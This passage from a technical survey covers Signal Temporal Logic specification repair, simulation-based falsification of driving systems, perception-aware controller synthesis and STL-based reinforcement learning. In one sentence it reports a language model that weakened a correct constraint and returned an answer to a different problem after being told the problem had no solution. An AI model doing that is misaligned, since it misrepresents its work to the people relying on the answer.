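The left-turn repair makes the program feasible, but a real car may be unable to carry it out. The car would need an acceleration of 11.903, almost 12 times what the designer had allowed. In meters per second squared, that is more than the acceleration of gravity and beyond the grip of ordinary tires, though the units may not be meters, since the lanes in the simulation are only 0.4 units apart. The method can change the acceleration limit because the limit is part of the STL formula. If the limit describes what the engine and brakes can do, the designer has to exclude it from repair.

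Ghosh and colleagues protected the traffic-light rule. A human designer might have added an exception that lets a car already in the intersection finish crossing after the light changes. The method cannot generate this exception because it would change the structure of the formula.

The aircraft repair is easier to act on. After a generator fails, the controller must confirm that one switch is open before it closes another. Each switch can take 80 ms, so the circuit may be without power for 160 ms, which exceeds the 100 ms limit. Reducing each delay to 40 ms would bring the total down to 80 ms. An engineer can look for faster switches or ask whether the equipment tolerates a longer interruption.

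In the lane change, the solver took 1.4 of the 2 seconds to find an IIS of 39 constraints, and in the left turn it took 2.2 of the 5 seconds to find one of 56. The lane change became infeasible 1.2 seconds into the run, so a moving car could not wait for this diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues intend the method mainly for debugging specifications at design time. They did not test whether designers found the repairs useful or whether the repairs matched what they had meant.

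### Relaxing deadlines and dropping tasks

Some spatial requirements cannot be relaxed. A robot that has to pick up an object from a shelf must reach the object, but it may be able to arrive late. In *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022) therefore keep the thresholds fixed and minimize the change in timing. If a task is due between 5 and 10 seconds and the robot can first complete it at 15, the window becomes 5 to 15 seconds. The designer sets a maximum extension, and the method drops any task that would exceed it. Buyukkocak and Aksaray point out that the earlier interval repair does not minimize the change in timing because it derives its intervals from threshold slacks.

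*A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) gives an example of a repair that weakens a task more than necessary. A robot must reach a region within 2 seconds and stay there for 8, but it needs at least 3.75 seconds to get there. In Malik's reimplementation of the 2016 method, the predicates needed no slack from 3.8 to 10 seconds, and the repair assigned this interval to both "eventually" and "always". The repaired formula requires a stay of only 6.2 seconds, although a later deadline alone would have been enough.

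Malik also checked the trajectories between samples. Of 54 runs of the reimplementation on simulated drone tasks, 30 finished, and 26 of those violated the formula in continuous time. The violations Malik describes in detail are 5 mm or less, much smaller than the overlap in the intersection example.

Malik's own method avoids time steps by turning the timing requirements into a conservative condition on the initial state. It took about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with about 1.1 seconds for the reimplementation. It kept the full 8-second stay but moved the deadline to 16.6 seconds, much later than necessary. In another test, it rejected about 44% of the initial states from which the task was feasible. Its continuous-time guarantee also assumes that a controller with certain properties exists.

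### Choosing what should give way

Another approach is partial satisfaction, in which the controller meets as much of the specification as it can. Cardona and Vasile's version ranks the parts of the specification in a fixed priority order. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, object that a fixed order cannot adapt to the situation. They divide the requirements into negotiable and non-negotiable ones and find the smallest total relaxation of the negotiable ones. They then search plans that relax the requirements by a similar amount for those in which no risk can be reduced without increasing another.

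In one of Wu and Lyu's simulations, an out-of-control car approaches from behind while the controlled car waits at a red light. The smallest relaxation moves the controlled car slightly into the emergency lane. The refined plan breaks the lane rule by more but gets the car out of danger sooner. A person still has to decide which rules are negotiable, and Wu and Lyu's choice is debatable. They allow the safe distances to pedestrians and cyclists to be relaxed, but not the requirement to stay on the drivable area.

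Their later paper, *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (Wu and Lyu, 2026), limits how far each requirement can be relaxed. For example, a required gap of 2 m might shrink to 1 m but no further. In a simulation with a pedestrian ahead and an ambulance behind, the car following the plan with the smallest relaxation braked slowly and nearly hit the pedestrian. With the new method, the car left the lane and passed safely. Comparing the plans took up to 2.67 seconds in this scenario and 44.8 seconds in a highway scenario with more agents, but each simulation step covered only 0.1 seconds. Wu and Lyu computed the controls offline, so they have not shown that a moving car could use the method.

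### Specifications written by language models

Language models can now translate a spoken or typed instruction into an STL formula, so a specification may also be infeasible because the formula doesn't express what the person meant. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines such a translator with the IIS diagnosis from 2016. When a drone's task is infeasible, a language model uses the original instruction and the conflicting predicates to choose whether to relax a threshold or the timing, and the solver computes the amount. The method never relaxes the constraints for obstacles and no-fly zones.

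In the one repair example from Ping and colleagues, a simulated drone had to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle blocked the direct route. The system extended the deadline to 30 seconds and left the goal and obstacle unchanged. They also flew a real drone on a search task but report no repair during that flight, so the evidence that a language model chooses the right kind of repair is a single simulated case.

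Their translator reproduced the reference formula exactly for 98.0% of test instructions. Some of the remaining errors may produce formulas that are feasible but wrong, and an IIS cannot help find these because there is no conflict to diagnose. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes the same problem outside STL, where a program can run successfully even though the model left out a constraint or used the wrong objective.

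When constraints conflict, the form of the feedback matters. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), which also covers other kinds of constraints, gives an example in which a language model was told only that a problem had no solution. It weakened a correct constraint and returned an answer to a different problem. When the model was given a minimal set of conflicting constraints, much like an IIS, it was more likely to identify the original problem as impossible. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), a checker identifies the physically impossible part of a mission, and a language model explains the problem to the human operator, who can decide what to change.

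## From control synthesis to assurance of systems with learned components

In September 2017, Seshia and colleagues presented nine results from VeHICaL's first year. Neither STL synthesis nor specification repair was among them, although the ramp-metering controller from that May had used STL. One of the nine was the verification of learning-enabled systems, which are physical systems with components trained from data. By the time of Seshia and colleagues' 2019 overview, such systems had become central to the project's work on assurance, and specifications served mainly to test existing controllers.

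Shared researchers link the two periods more than citations do. Shromona Ghosh, the repair paper's first author, worked on most of the later tools, as did Seshia. The most direct continuation of the synthesis work is a 2018 paper on two-player games by Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and four of the repair paper's authors, which appears in VeHICaL's publication list. The paper concerns dominant strategies, control sequences that succeed against everything an opponent can do.

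*Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) addresses the same problem with a counterexample-guided loop and illustrates it with rock, paper, scissors. Suppose the aim is not to lose. If the loop first proposes rock, the counterexample is paper. It then proposes scissors, which beats paper but loses to rock, and then paper, which ties with paper and beats rock but loses to scissors. Every move loses to one of these three counterexamples, so the loop stops.

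The method requires a limit on how fast robustness can change with the inputs, to keep the loop from running forever when inputs are continuous. If a control sequence fails by 0.3 and robustness changes by at most 1 per unit of input, every sequence less than 0.3 away fails too, so one counterexample rules out a whole region.

### Why learned perception is hard to specify

Both 2016 methods need a formula for the requirement and a model that a solver can handle. A neural network that interprets camera images usually has neither. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that it is very hard, if not impossible, to formally specify a task such as recognizing objects. For example, nobody can specify which pixel values make an image show a pedestrian.

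Some partial properties are easier to state. Moving a car across an image should not change whether the network detects it, and a small change to the pixels should not change the output. But a network that never detects a car has both properties. Seshia, Desai and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle, for example with the STL formula "always, if the car is moving, its distance from other objects is greater than Δ".

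They also propose comparing scenes instead of pixels, requiring similar arrangements of cars and pedestrians to produce similar outputs. This requires defining which scenes count as similar. The vehicle's specification can show where to look for dangerous errors, but it does not specify what the network itself must do.

### Searching for failures

A formula for the whole vehicle is useful even when synthesis is impractical, because engineers can simulate the vehicle and check the result against the formula. Falsification searches in simulation for behavior that violates a specification. It changes the conditions to make robustness negative, rather than changing the controller to keep robustness positive, as synthesis does.

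Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, applied this to automatic emergency braking. A color image of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values, far too many to search together with every speed and distance. Their method narrows the search first:

1. Replace the image classifier with a perfect one and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision.
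2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the one that is always wrong.
4. Generate images that match these conditions and look for errors by the real classifier.
5. Simulate the full system with those errors to see whether they cause a collision.

The third step treats constant error as the worst case. A classifier that detects an obstacle only intermittently might cause a different failure, which this step could miss.

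In the first case study, radar covered distances up to 30 m, and the braking system needed the camera beyond that. The classifier, AlexNet, missed a stationary car in the middle of the road in a dim image. When the simulated car started 40 m away at 25 mph, the braking system then had a robustness of −24.60. The requirement was a positive distance to the obstacle, so this value means the car traveled 24.6 m past it. The system also failed when the car started 45 m away at 27 mph, with a robustness of −23.86. Moving the obstacle to one side let the classifier recognize it and raised the robustness to 9.09.

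Other mistakes were harmless. An error at 28 mph and 50 m still left a margin of 9.93, and another classifier's error at 4.88 m had no effect because the system relied on radar at that distance. In a second case study, a network that detected cows on the road was 95% accurate on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images that the search found led to a collision.

### VerifAI and Scenic

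The project's later toolkit, *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), made this kind of testing easier to set up. It combines a simulator, a search method and a monitor that scores each run. VeHICaL, DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and several other funders supported the work. By default, the monitor uses metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL and also has timed operators and a robustness score.

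Users describe the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. A Scenic program can place one car on a lane's center line and another 5 to 8 m behind it, then generate many scenes that fit the description. Some of VerifAI's search methods don't use earlier results, while others use the monitor's scores to choose the next scene. A table of failures helps the designer find what the failures have in common.

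In one example, a disabled car and traffic cones block the road. The controlled car follows its lane until a neural network estimates that the cones are less than 15 m away, then changes lanes. The specification requires a minimum distance from the cones and no overshoot during the lane change. At 10 m/s, a correct estimate leaves 1.5 seconds before the car would reach the cones, but only 0.6 seconds remain if the network doesn't recognize them until they are 6 m away.

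VerifAI varies the objects' positions and orientations, the disabled car's color, and the controlled car's speed and reaction time. To see how the score helps, suppose the controlled car must stay at least 1 m from the cones. Its closest approach is 2.0 m when the disabled car is white, 1.5 m when it is red and 0.6 m when it is orange, so the margins are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.4. A yes-or-no monitor would pass both the white and red cases, but the smaller margin for red indicates that it is more dangerous and worth exploring further.

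In the experiment, the search found that the network could not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The controlled car started its lane change too late and crashed into the disabled car. An engineer can act on this explanation, for example by adding similar images to the training data.

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues also recreated a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which stopped traffic hid a self-driving car and a turning car from each other. They used variations of the scene to work out how much warning a connected intersection would have to give. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes using VerifAI to find failures in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for taxiing aircraft, and improve its design.

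### Building a controller around perception errors

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, bring synthesis back into this process. They leave the perception module unchanged and look for a controller that tolerates its errors. The module is too complex to use directly in synthesis, so they use a surrogate instead, a simple model that gives a range of possible outputs for each state.

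The loop begins with a surrogate that assumes perfect perception:

1. Search for controller parameters that keep the car safe with every output the surrogate allows.
2. Test this controller in simulation with the real perception module, using VerifAI to look for violations.
3. If VerifAI finds none within a fixed number of attempts, stop and accept the controller.
4. Otherwise, add the failed runs to the data and fit a new surrogate.
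5. Go back to the first step. Give up if no controller works with the surrogate or if the new data leaves the surrogate unchanged.

To fit the surrogate, the method groups the data from failed runs into clusters. It draws the smallest box around the states in each cluster, then uses linear programming to find a lower and an upper bound that contain all the cluster's measurements. Where boxes overlap, the surrogate allows the outputs from each of them. Outside the boxes, it assumes that perception is correct.

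The first experiment is lane keeping on a straight road in the Webots simulator. The car starts up to 0.4 m from the lane center, at 15 to 25 km/h and with a heading error of up to 0.25 radians. It must stay within 1 m of the center, and within 4 seconds it must be within 0.3 m of the center with a heading error of at most 0.1 radians. The heading measurement is accurate, but the camera-based estimate of the distance from the center can be wrong. The steering command is the heading error times p₁ plus the estimated distance times p₂.

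Assuming perfect perception, the method chose p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8. VerifAI then found violations that had not appeared in uniformly random tests. After a couple of rounds, using data from only 11 failed runs, the method chose p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63, and VerifAI found no more violations. The weight on heading relative to the camera estimate had risen from about 0.6 to 6.2, so the new controller relies much more on heading, which is the accurate measurement.

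In the second experiment, a car must stop before traffic cones without being hit from behind. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones. Above a threshold p₁, the controller ignores this estimate and slows to a speed p₂. Below the threshold, it brakes at v²/(2d), which is just enough to stop from speed v within the estimated distance d.

The first solution used a threshold of 25 m and a speed of 7.02 m/s. In some runs, the network estimated that distant cones were less than 25 m away, so the car braked too early and the car behind hit it. Updating the surrogate removed most of these failures. The remaining ones occurred when a broken-down car near the cones was similar in color to them.

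The final controller used a distance of 16.5 m and a speed of 7.6 m/s, and VerifAI found no further violations. The method used 40 counterexamples in all. If the estimate is correct at 16.5 m, stopping requires a deceleration of 7.6²/33, or about 1.75 m/s², which is below the limit of 2.5 m/s². The surrogate also showed that the network could miss the cones entirely beyond about 35 m.

These results are evidence from simulation and do not prove that the controllers are safe. The search may have missed failures, and the surrogate is optimistic in places without data because it assumes perfect perception outside its boxes. The method also relies on an expert to choose which variables matter, supply a model of the car's motion that covers everything the simulator can do, and design the form of the controller. In the braking experiment, the surrogate did not include the car behind, so even a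 proof that the surrogate was safe would not have ruled out a rear-end collision. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues acknowledge both the need for expertise and the limits of falsification.

The reference list includes neither of the 2016 methods papers. One source cited for this style of synthesis is *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), a research agenda that shares three authors with the repair paper. The only other links to the 2016 methods are shared authors and similar ideas. As in PrSTL, perception errors make the controller more conservative, but here they appear as ranges instead of probabilities. The loop also resembles the one for hostile environments, although a search over two parameters replaces the MILP.

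### Protection when the model or controller is wrong

A controller can be safe in a model and fail on the real system. Engineers can allow for this by finding the largest difference between the two trajectories, then enlarging obstacles and shrinking targets by that amount. In *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*, Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019) count only cases where the controller is safe in the model but not on the system. They tested lane keeping with a simulated car as the "real" system. The car stayed within 0.5 m of the lane center in 2,519 of 2,964 scenarios, and the distance calculated from the other 445 was 0.34 m. The model must therefore stay within 0.16 m of the center, which rules out some of the original starting positions. They cite the 2016 repair paper for using a similar measure to find assumptions about the environment, and note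 that the earlier version needed simple linear models, whereas theirs needs only simulated runs.

Another option is to monitor the controller while it runs. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) pairs a fast but uncertified controller with a slower one certified as safe. A decision module regularly checks whether the system could become unsafe before the next check, and switches to the safe controller if so. It switches back once the safety margin is large enough. Desai and colleagues tested this on a surveillance drone in simulation and in flight, including with deliberately introduced faults. The safety guarantee assumes accurate estimates of the drone's state, and the case study used fixed, known obstacles and no wind. SOTER can therefore protect against a bad learned controller, but a perception error could also cause the decision module to choose the wrong controller.

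### Learning the specification

All these methods start with a specification someone has written. VeHICaL researchers also tried to learn specifications from people's behavior. In an example from the 2018 overview by Seshia and colleagues, a robot watches demonstrations on a grid of colored tiles. It has to learn to reach yellow without stepping on red and, if it steps on blue, to visit brown before yellow. A logical formula can express the last rule, but a score for each tile cannot, because the rule depends on where the robot has already been. The formula can also be combined with other requirements.

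Two more papers on the project's list concern logical properties of recorded signals. Some of these properties contain a number and become easier to satisfy as it rises. For example, each recording has a smallest c for which "speed is always at most c" holds, and these values give a simple way to compare recordings. Another group learned what distance from obstacles people consider safe. A robot could then move in a way that showed an observer it had detected an obstacle, which reduced false alarms.

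Repair changes the numbers in a formula, while learning from demonstrations can produce the formula itself. But the same demonstrations may fit several rules. For example, if nobody in the demonstrations steps on a blue tile, they give no evidence about what should happen after someone does.

### Current work

Work on Scenic and VerifAI has continued after VeHICaL, and some of it is meant to provide stronger evidence than a search that finds no failures. *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a framework that verifies learning-enabled systems part by part, with probabilistic guarantees. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) cites both compositional falsification and VerifAI. Statistical model checking uses random runs to bound the probability of failure. For example, 299 independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability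 is below 1%. That bound applies only to the distribution of scenes the engineer chose, so the scenarios still need to be realistic.

Other researchers are working on those scenarios. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) uses scenario descriptions to search recorded data, which can help engineers check whether a simulated situation also occurs on real roads. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a driving benchmark with several objectives per scenario. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), language models draft STL formulas that describe dangerous situations for testing.

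Research on control synthesis has also continued, mostly outside the original group. *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis* (2025), which cites Sadigh and Kapoor, treats the interaction with other agents as a game in which one side moves first and the other responds. VeHICaL used the same type of game in its early work on how human drivers react to autonomous cars.

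STL can also guide reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect rewards and so does not need a model of the system. Robustness, which seems a natural reward, depends on past states as well as the current one. For example, if a robot has 30 steps to return to the center after reaching a target, its best action depends on both its current position and when it reached the target. Storing the full history solves this problem but becomes impractical for long tasks.

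In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) instead translate the formula into an automaton that tracks unfinished requirements and their deadlines. The controller receives this information and the current observation, and its reward depends on the automaton's progress. They prove that a controller earning the maximum expected reward satisfies the formula with probability 1.

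The method was tested on five simulated control tasks, including robot arms and a cart balancing a pole. A position signal had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. In the harder version, it also had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. After up to 400,000 training steps, the method satisfied the harder specification in all or nearly all test runs. Controllers trained directly on robustness did much worse on that specification, even with access to 500 past observations.

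Bozkurt and colleagues cite Sadigh and Kapoor only as earlier work on uncertain environments. Both methods give predicates probabilities, but Sadigh and Kapoor's PrSTL derives them from sensor data, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues use a function that the designer chooses to encourage wider margins. In their worked example, a position 0.1 inside the target boundary counts as satisfying the predicate with probability 0.6.

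The automaton's memory was also limited to 50 entries in the experiments. A specification that creates many overlapping deadlines could fill it. The method then discards new entries, and the controller loses the reward attached to them.
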